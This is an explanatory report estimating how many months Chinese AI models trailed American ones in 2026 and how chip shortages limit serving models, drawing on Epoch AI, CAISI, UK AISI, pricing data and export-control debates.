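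## How far behind are Chinese models, and what does the gap show?

The most careful comparisons put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones in 2026. The gap narrowed in the first half of the year and has probably widened since, to six or seven months by autumn. Other measures put it at a few percent or a few weeks, mostly because they use easier tests or are based on which answers users prefer. Given the two countries' chip supplies, a lag of roughly seven months would be expected even if their algorithms were equally good.

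### Measuring a lag in months

A capability lag is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and another country matching it. Epoch AI measures this lag across many skills by combining test scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains that the index gives each test a difficulty, which is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. This lets analysts compare models that took different tests.

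According to Epoch AI, every frontier model on this index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also compared open-weight models from any country with closed ones, and the open-weight models have been four months and 8 points behind since January 2026. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The same gap in points can correspond to different lengths of time because American scores rise in bursts. The top score hardly moved between August and mid-November 2025, then rose about 9 points by late April.

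The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a simpler version of the method. If a model has ability *θ* and a question has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of solving it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ*−*δ*)</sup>).

CAISI (2026) fitted this equation to the results of 35 models on 16 tests, scaling ability so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If GPT-5.5 solves a task nine times in ten, V4 Pro should solve it about four times in ten. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

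CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model in June. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, and in cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The institute ran 70 narrow tests and matched open-weight models to the closed models with the most similar results. It found a somewhat longer lag on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack.

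| Measure | Models compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Chinese with American | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI's index | Open-weight with closed | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, five subject areas | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, four subject areas | GLM-5.2 with American | June 2026 | About 6 months |
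| UK AISI, cybersecurity | Open-weight with closed | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's method | Kimi K3 with American | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The gap for Kimi K3 is a range because it can be measured from either of two American models. Kimi K3 scored slightly above GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released in early February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March.

### Gaps in percent

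Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index put the gap at only 2.7% on a leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If the top model has about 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points, so users prefer its answer about 56% of the time. The percentage has little meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing how often users are predicted to prefer each model.

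Votes also measure something different from success at hard tasks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of web page designs, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Users can quickly judge how a page looks, but they would struggle to tell which of two long programs has a hidden error.

Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models were 9% behind in May 2026 and 6% behind in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the year before, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. On a test with a maximum score, a gap in points shrinks as both models approach the maximum. A lag in months avoids this problem because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change when the leader first reached a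 given score.

After K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The chamber put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks in its headline. K3 trailed only two very recent American models on Artificial Analysis' index, but scaling01 still calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index.

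### Why the same model gets such different results

DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old, while CAISI's tests suggested it was eight months behind. The scores below come from CAISI's tests of V4 Pro and its later tests of GLM-5.2.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Public | 100% | 97% | 99% |
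| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly private | 79% | 46% | – |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | Public | 71% | 32% | 39% |

The usual explanation is that developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, but not on private ones. The PortBench results fit this explanation. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored far below the older Opus 4.6, which got 60%. However, V4 Pro's widest gap is on the hacking challenges, which are public. These challenges take many steps, which magnifies small differences in error rates. Kimi K2 Thinking showed a similar pattern in late 2025. In CAISI's tests, it beat Anthropic's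 older Opus 4 on science questions (84% to 79%) but lost on software tasks (56% to 67%).

Private tests don't always favor American models either. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test in which models produce spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. But it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

The clearest evidence of how much the choice of tests matters came in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* had given Moonshot's newest model 55 points and fourth place on its index. Artificial Analysis (2026) then replaced several tests, so that private questions or answers made up 60% of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. This change alone widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from 3 points to 12. The new tests were also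 harder, so the 9 extra points don't measure how much Moonshot had tuned its model to public questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worst on a revised expert-level exam (37%, against 68% for Opus 5.5) and on scientific research tasks (34%, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra). It came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work, with 67%, which supports the 65.7% reported in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

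Developers also choose which results to publish. scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tests Moonshot reported for K3 covered vision or AI agents, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or very long texts. In early results from Epoch AI, K3 scored lower than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The same model can also score very differently depending on how long its user lets it work. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the new index at its highest effort setting but 35 at its lowest, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro. The highest setting cost ten times as much per task. Most comparisons use the highest setting, so they measure what a model can do regardless of price rather than what a typical customer gets.

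Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and selected organizations got the model in April. The public got Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's index, in June. Measured against Anthropic's internal models instead of its public ones, Chinese companies were therefore more than three months further behind. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but nobody has comparable dates for them. In July scaling01 suspected that American companies had stronger unreleased models, and by late October three new American models led Artificial Analysis' rankings.

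Kimi K3 scored 32% on building attacks in a joint cybersecurity test by the American and British institutes, above GLM-5.2's 24% but well below the leading American models. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated company network, K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, against 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and only a few closed models had completed it before.

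Kimi K3.1 Pro will probably look even worse on such tests, because Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from its training. This lowered its score on the company's own test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Its cybersecurity scores are therefore a poor guide to its general ability.

### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI says it committed in advance to the tests behind its eight-month figure, rather than picking ones on which DeepSeek would do badly. It also reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on the graduate science test, to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders can't examine the private questions, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the chip export rules. It isn't clear which result the department would prefer, since a long lag suggests that the controls work and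 a short one helps to justify stricter controls.

The weighting is a more serious problem. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and V4 Pro's result in abstract reasoning came from a single test, on which it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. The later assessment of GLM-5.2 covered only the other four areas, which may partly explain why the estimated gap shrank from eight months to six. CAISI's equation also assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well, while Epoch AI estimates this separately for each test.

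CAISI limited how much text a model could process in each long task. The limits were the same for every model, but they could lower the score of one that needs more text to reach the right answer. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking challenges from a sample of them.

None of these objections seems large enough to reduce the estimated lag from eight months to two. The British institute, using its own tests, placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which implies a lag of five to eight months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months using yet another set of tests.

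### Converting months into compute

Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year. A follower that is *m* months behind has as much as the leader had *m* months ago, so the gap between them is

*R* = *G*<sup>*m*/12</sup>.

Conversely, a compute gap of *R* predicts a lag of 12 × ln *R* / ln *G* months. Under an older estimate that training compute grows 4.1× a year, *G* is 12.3 if algorithms improve 3× a year. A seven-month lag then corresponds to a 4.3-fold compute gap, and a tenfold gap predicts a lag of 11 months. The newer estimate of 5× a year for compute growth raises *G* to 15.

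| Yearly improvement in algorithms | *G* | Gap equal to seven months | Lag predicted by a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 3.8× | 12 months |
| 3× | 15 | 4.9× | 10 months |
| 6× | 30 | 7.3× | 8 months |

The formula assumes that ability depends only on effective training compute and that the leader's effective compute grows steadily. The last column also assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms at any given time. These are all simplifications. For example, Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training, which the usual estimates of training compute may not capture.

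The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which at a *G* of 15 predicts a lag of just under nine months. ChinaTalk estimates that China has an eighth of the world's compute, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which predicts a lag of about eight months. The measured lags are close to that or a little shorter, so the difference in compute leaves little of the national lag unexplained.

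The gap between individual training runs is bigger. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train Kimi K2 Thinking, while OpenAI used 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5, the leading model a few months earlier. The formula predicts a lag of about 12 months for this 16-fold gap, but K2 Thinking scored the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was less than seven months old. If the formula is right, Moonshot got about 3.5 times as much out of each operation as OpenAI. Ordinary algorithmic progress in the three months between the releases of GPT-5 and K2 Thinking would account for a factor of 1.3 of that difference.

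The rest may be an error in the estimates. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's training compute, and Epoch AI labels its estimate speculative. GPT-5 also scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, so training compute poorly predicts how any two models will compare.

### What could explain a short lag

Several explanations fit a lag of six or seven months, and they have different implications for export controls. For example, stricter enforcement would lengthen the lag if Chinese companies are getting around the controls, but it would have less effect if they are quick to adopt published methods.

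| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods spread quickly | Chinese designs are as efficient as American ones | Both designs trained on the same text with the same compute |
| Distillation | Short lags in skills that American models demonstrate, long ones in skills they refuse to use | One model trained with and without another model's answers |
| Diverted or rented chips | Training runs larger than legal imports and Chinese chips allow | Records of the chips used for each model |
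| Stockpiles from before the controls | A lag that grows as old chips fall further behind new ones | Type and purchase date of those chips |
| Diminishing returns to compute | Small gaps in scores, but not in months | Results on tasks with no maximum score |

Diminishing returns explain the short lag less well than they first seem to. They make a tenfold gap in compute look small on a test, but they also make the leader's own progress look slower on that test, so the lag in months stays the same. They would shorten the lag only if they led American companies to stop enlarging their models.

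Kimi K3's weak cybersecurity results are consistent with distillation but don't prove it. Stockpiles probably matter less with each generation, because many of the chips in China's supply are now H20s, domestic chips or rented chips. Nobody outside the companies has the records needed to measure the other effects.

Two changes in autumn 2026 may help to separate distillation from rented chips as explanations for the size of the gap. Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October, according to Tom's Hardware, and the US rule on rented chips took effect on November 19. Because the changes came close together, a longer lag for Chinese companies as a group wouldn't show which one caused it. But Moonshot and Alibaba depend on foreign data centers more than some of their rivals do. If those two fall behind the other Chinese developers in 2027, rented chips were probably important.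 If all of them slow down equally, distillation becomes the likelier cause.

### Is the lag growing?

The lag shrank in the first half of 2026. CAISI measured it at eight months for V4 Pro in April and six for GLM-5.2 in June, and K3 appeared to cut it to about five in July. An Epoch AI report cited by Tom's Hardware then put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On Artificial Analysis' new index, Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 12 points in late October, and Claude Fable 5.2 led K3.1 Pro by 18 (65 to 47) in late November. The tests didn't change in that month, so the gap grew because the leading American model was better. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could reach nine months as chip rental and distillation become harder.

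These figures all fall within the 4-to-14-month range that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. Each major release can move the lag by a month or two, and the uncertainty in each estimate is about as large, so a few months of data can't establish a trend. According to The Decoder, CAISI's cybersecurity trend lines for both countries have risen since early 2025, with China's consistently lower.

Forecasts of when China will catch up depend heavily on the index used. scaling01 extended both countries' trends and found that China would overtake the United States in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' old index but would never catch up on Epoch AI's. scaling01 also estimated that China would match Mythos Preview about nine months after its limited release in April 2026 based on the trends of the fastest Chinese companies, or 11 months based on the national trend. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable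 Pacing*, Qian points out that China has consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, while commentators have kept describing it as catching up or about to win.

Developers in other countries are further behind. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer, trailed both the United States and China in May 2025, despite having easier access to chips than Chinese developers. Its Medium 3 model, released that month, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier, scored 139.3. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though it belongs to an American company. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's models as both American and British.

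## Where does a shortage of chips hurt most once a model exists?

Once a model exists, a shortage of chips mainly limits how many people and tasks it can serve. The lags in the previous section don't measure this, because they compare only the best that each country's models can do. Chinese developers have released models close to the frontier and then had to pause new subscriptions or ration use. American developers have had shortages too, so export controls are only part of the reason.

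### Why serving users can take more chips than training

A shortage of chips hurts most when a developer serves its model to users, because a training run can take twice as long but users won't wait twice as long for every answer. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could complete the first stage of training for a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. With half as many chips, the run would take about twice as long.

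ByteDance's Doubao models handled more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026). Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly small model. At that rate, Doubao's traffic would need 170,000 to 260,000 of these chips. ByteDance uses different models and chips, so this is only a rough comparison.

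Each answer also takes more computing than it used to. Li Boxun, an executive at a Chinese computing company, told the same newspaper that an early chatbot exchange used a few hundred Chinese characters. Reasoning models raised the average to about 10,000 tokens, and in 2026 it passed 50,000. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, Lennart Heim of RAND explained that a model that takes ten seconds to answer instead of one keeps its chips away from other users for ten times as long.

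Memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text, because the chip has to read the weights it needs from memory for each new token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token. At one byte per weight, a chip that reads 4 terabytes per second can generate at most about 108 tokens per second for a single user, however fast it does arithmetic. A chip can use each read of the weights to serve many users at once, but each user's conversation also takes up memory.

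Huawei's chips are better suited to serving than to training. The Ascend 950DT has 17% of the peak speed of Nvidia's GB200 on 8-bit numbers but half its memory speed, according to TecnoAndroid. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as an Ascend chip but about three times as much serving. Serving can also use a mixture of chips in separate clusters, while a large training run needs thousands of matching chips that work together.

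Individual Chinese chips are at a greater disadvantage in training models than in running them. But the small number of chips limits running models more than training them, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory keeps that number small. Heim therefore expected US restrictions on this memory to hurt the use of models more than their training.

### What a fixed stock of chips can do in a day

A group of chips that can process *T* tokens a day can complete *T*/*n* tasks a day if each task takes *n* tokens. Cunningham's realistic estimate for 16,000 Huawei chips is 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models. The table uses the middle of the estimated range for each model, about 4 trillion for V4-Pro and 14 trillion for V4-Flash.

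| Tokens per task | Tasks a day with V4-Pro | Tasks a day with V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 million | 1.4 billion |
| 50,000 | 80 million | 280 million |
| 1,000,000 (a long job for an AI agent) | 4 million | 14 million |

At 50,000 tokens each, 80 million tasks a day would give each person in China about one task every two and a half weeks. Switching from V4-Pro to V4-Flash would increase capacity as much as having 3.5 times as many chips, if the smaller model does the job well enough.

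An efficiency gain helps less than its headline number if it speeds up only part of the work. DeepSeek made its Ascend chips write text 2.75× faster through better software, as an earlier section described. Suppose the chips spend half their time reading prompts and half writing answers. The gain in tasks is then

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 2.75) ≈ 1.47,

which would raise 80 million tasks a day to about 117 million. If the company also stored its work on text that the model had already read, and this cut the reading time by 90%, the combined gain would be about 4.3×. Even that would not quite make up for the fivefold growth in tokens per exchange that Li described.

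### Signs of a shortage in China

Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions on July 19, 2026, three days after it released Kimi K3. Demand had nearly reached the company's capacity within 48 hours, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Existing subscribers kept their access, though many users found K3 slower than the leading American models. CNA's *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* reports that in October the company apologized for limiting use after the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro and offered subscribers a week's worth of extra usage. It also adjusted the model to write shorter answers and hand less work to other agents.

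When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it said it could serve only a limited volume until Huawei's new chips arrived in the second half of the year, according to the South China Morning Post. The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were soon asking Huawei for the same chips.

In August DeepSeek began to charge twice as much during Beijing's working hours as at other times. It said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", but The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises peak prices of flagship AI models* linked the increase to the company's plans to go public. The April prices below come from Fortune (2026).

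| Price per million output tokens | April list price | Just before the change | Peak hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | $3.48 | $0.87 | $3.96 | $1.98 |
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.28 | $1.32 | $0.66 |

V4-Pro's price rose more than fourfold mainly because DeepSeek had been selling it at a 75% discount. Its new peak price is only 14% above the April list price, and its off-peak price is 43% below that list price. But V4-Flash became much more expensive at all hours. Charging more at busy times makes sense for a company with a fixed stock of chips, although electricity companies do the same without any shortage.

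Prices elsewhere are mixed evidence. Tencent's cloud business raised the prices of its main models by more than 430% in March, but Toyo Keizai's *中国のクラウド大手がAI利用料を相次ぎ値上げ･有料化* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google had already raised their AI prices that year, and that server parts had become more expensive. Fortune reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had also raised prices and limited use. By August, OpenAI had cut one model's price by 80% and Anthropic had dropped a planned increase, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*. The American shortage may have eased while the Chinese one continued, but American companies were also trying to win back customers from cheaper Chinese rivals.

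Price cuts don't prove that a company has enough chips. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) notes that some Chinese developers cut prices by as much as 99% in the six months to November. Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro about a third below K3 (Exame, *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata*, 2026), but within days it had to apologize for limiting use.

### Kimi K3's cost per task

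Kimi K3 costs 40% to 50% less per token than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 10% less per task ($0.94 against $1.04). If the two models use a similar mix of input and output tokens, K3 needs roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens for the same work. Dean Ball, who leads a strategy team at OpenAI, called the model "very token hungry", according to The Decoder. Each extra token takes up chip time, so a model with a low price per token can still need a lot of chips.

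American companies also sell models that are cheaper than Moonshot AI's K3 and nearly as good. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra cost $0.55 per task and scored 55 points on Artificial Analysis' index. K3 scored 57. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60 but cost $2.75 per task, almost three times as much as K3.

### DeepSeek's live traffic on Huawei chips

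On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial part of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Its measurements from a two-hour period show that requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens and each user received about 138 tokens per second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That is fast enough for nearly any chat or coding tool. Most of the input was text the system had already processed, so a service whose users keep sending new documents would run more slowly.

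Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds on the Ascend chip, compared with 205 on a rival chip that DeepSeek did not name, Lianhe Zaobao reports. Few users would notice the difference. The gap in volume is larger. At off-peak prices, each Ascend chip earned about 118 yuan ($17) an hour, 37% of the rival's revenue. The Huawei chip would be the better buy if it cost less than 37% as much to purchase, power and maintain, but DeepSeek didn't publish those costs. Electricity may not be a disadvantage, because Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300.

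DeepSeek's statement is good evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips can run a popular service. It also means that DeepSeek needs about 2.7 of them to replace one of the rival's chips, which is hard because Huawei makes so few.

### Do Chinese companies publish weights because they lack chips?

Ball thinks a lack of chips partly explains why Chinese companies publish their models' weights. A company without enough chips to serve every customer loses less by letting others run its model on their own hardware, which would make open weights an accidental result of US export controls. But Ball attributes three quarters of the explanation to the Chinese government's failure to see the risks of powerful models. He also suggests that few customers would pay for a Chinese model that wasn't at the frontier. Ball has an interest in how people see open models, because OpenAI sells closed models that compete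 with free ones.

Kyle Chan stresses that companies also publish models to win users around the world. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that open Chinese models appeal especially to developers who care about cost. He noted that American companies with plenty of chips, such as Google and Nvidia, publish some of their models. Alibaba publishes models too, even though it runs a large cloud business and could earn money by serving them itself.

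Companies may therefore publish weights even without a chip shortage, but they give up less by publishing when they are short of chips. Alibaba and Tencent offered DeepSeek's V4 on their own clouds the day it was released. This reduced the load on DeepSeek's chips but didn't add to China's supply. Foreign users who download a model do add to the chips available for it, because they run it on hardware in their own countries. One way to test Ball's claim is to see whether companies such as Moonshot keep publishing their best models once they have enough chips to serve them.

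### Output depends on chips and on imported services

With the same algorithms everywhere, the work that AI does for a country each day is roughly

*Q* = *AK* + *M*,

where *K* is the number of chips it uses to serve its own people, *A* is the number of tasks each chip can do, and *M* is the number of tasks it buys from abroad. A published algorithm raises *A* for everyone, but a country with seven times as many chips still does seven times as many tasks. Heim compares the chips to a workforce, in which ten times the compute means ten times as many AI "employees".

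The gap in the economic value of AI's work is probably smaller than the gap in tasks, since people use scarce chips for the most valuable work first. If value grows with the square root of the number of tasks, for example, a sevenfold gap in tasks becomes a 2.6-fold gap in value. Nobody has measured this relationship well enough to estimate how much growth a country loses to a chip shortage.

Heim also describes a cycle in which a company with few chips serves fewer users, collects less data and revenue, and can then afford fewer chips for its next model. Higher prices can offset some of the lost revenue. Z.AI raised the price of its hosted models by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 and still processed far more requests than in the previous quarter, according to the Business Times article on tokens.

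A country short of chips can import AI services instead. At $0.94 each, a million tasks a day would cost about $340 million a year. If each task is worth $3 to the company that orders it, the importing country gains about $2.06 per task and the rest goes to the foreign provider. Most countries can buy these services, but Chinese companies have much less access to the leading American models. A shortage of chips therefore hurts China more than it would hurt a country that can buy them freely.

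### Open weights and cloud access where chips are scarce

A country with few chips can download open weights, and nobody can switch them off, but it still needs hardware to run them. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. The weights alone would fill at least five of Nvidia's B300 chips, and a server with eight of the smaller B200s couldn't hold them along with the working memory needed to run the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights and would fit on one B300 at the same precision.

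Cloud access lets a country use a model without having the chips or controlling the model. It is often cheaper for occasional users. Renting 35 H100s to run K3 would cost a little over $1 million a year, as calculated in an earlier section, and the same money would buy about 3,000 tasks a day from Moonshot at $0.94 each. A university that needs fewer than that would probably do better to buy the service, unless its data has to stay in the country.

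Buyers depend on the provider's capacity as well as its government. Moonshot's pause affected new customers everywhere, and the US government's action in June cut off Anthropic's newest models worldwide. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns American allies against relying on AI services they don't control. But time differences can help buyers. 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Brasília is 8 p.m. to 5 a.m. in Beijing, so a Brazilian company pays DeepSeek's lower price throughout its working day and uses chips that might otherwise be idle.

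Chan says that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI clouds in emerging markets, and that developers from Japan to Africa build on Chinese open models. He also says Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Downloads are a weak measure of how much a country uses AI, though, because one copy can serve thousands of people or sit unused on a laptop.

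### Two readings of the controls

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thinks export controls have most of their effect after a model is finished. He expected Moonshot to need billions of dollars' worth of chips and energy to serve K3 to millions of people each month, and wrote that withholding advanced hardware reduces Chinese companies' ability to serve the world directly. Moonshot's paused subscriptions fit this view, since the company had one of the world's best models but could not sell it to everyone who wanted it.

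Chatham House argues instead that the controls matter less as models become more efficient. It expects the economic benefits to go to countries that spread AI through their economies fastest, often with small models that need few advanced chips. Cunningham's estimate that V4-Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, handles 70% of the company's agent traffic supports this, because it means even demanding work often goes to the smaller model.

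But efficient small models run on American chips too, and a country with more chips can run more copies of them. Small models help China most with routine work where demand levels off, such as translating text or answering customers' questions, and less if companies keep giving agents longer jobs. The growth from 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per exchange suggests that demand is far from leveling off, which supports Fedasiuk's reading for now.

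A shortage of chips for running a model limits a rival's economic output and the number of AI agents it can run. It does little to prevent a single dangerous use, such as finding one software flaw, because a few dozen chips may be enough to run the model.
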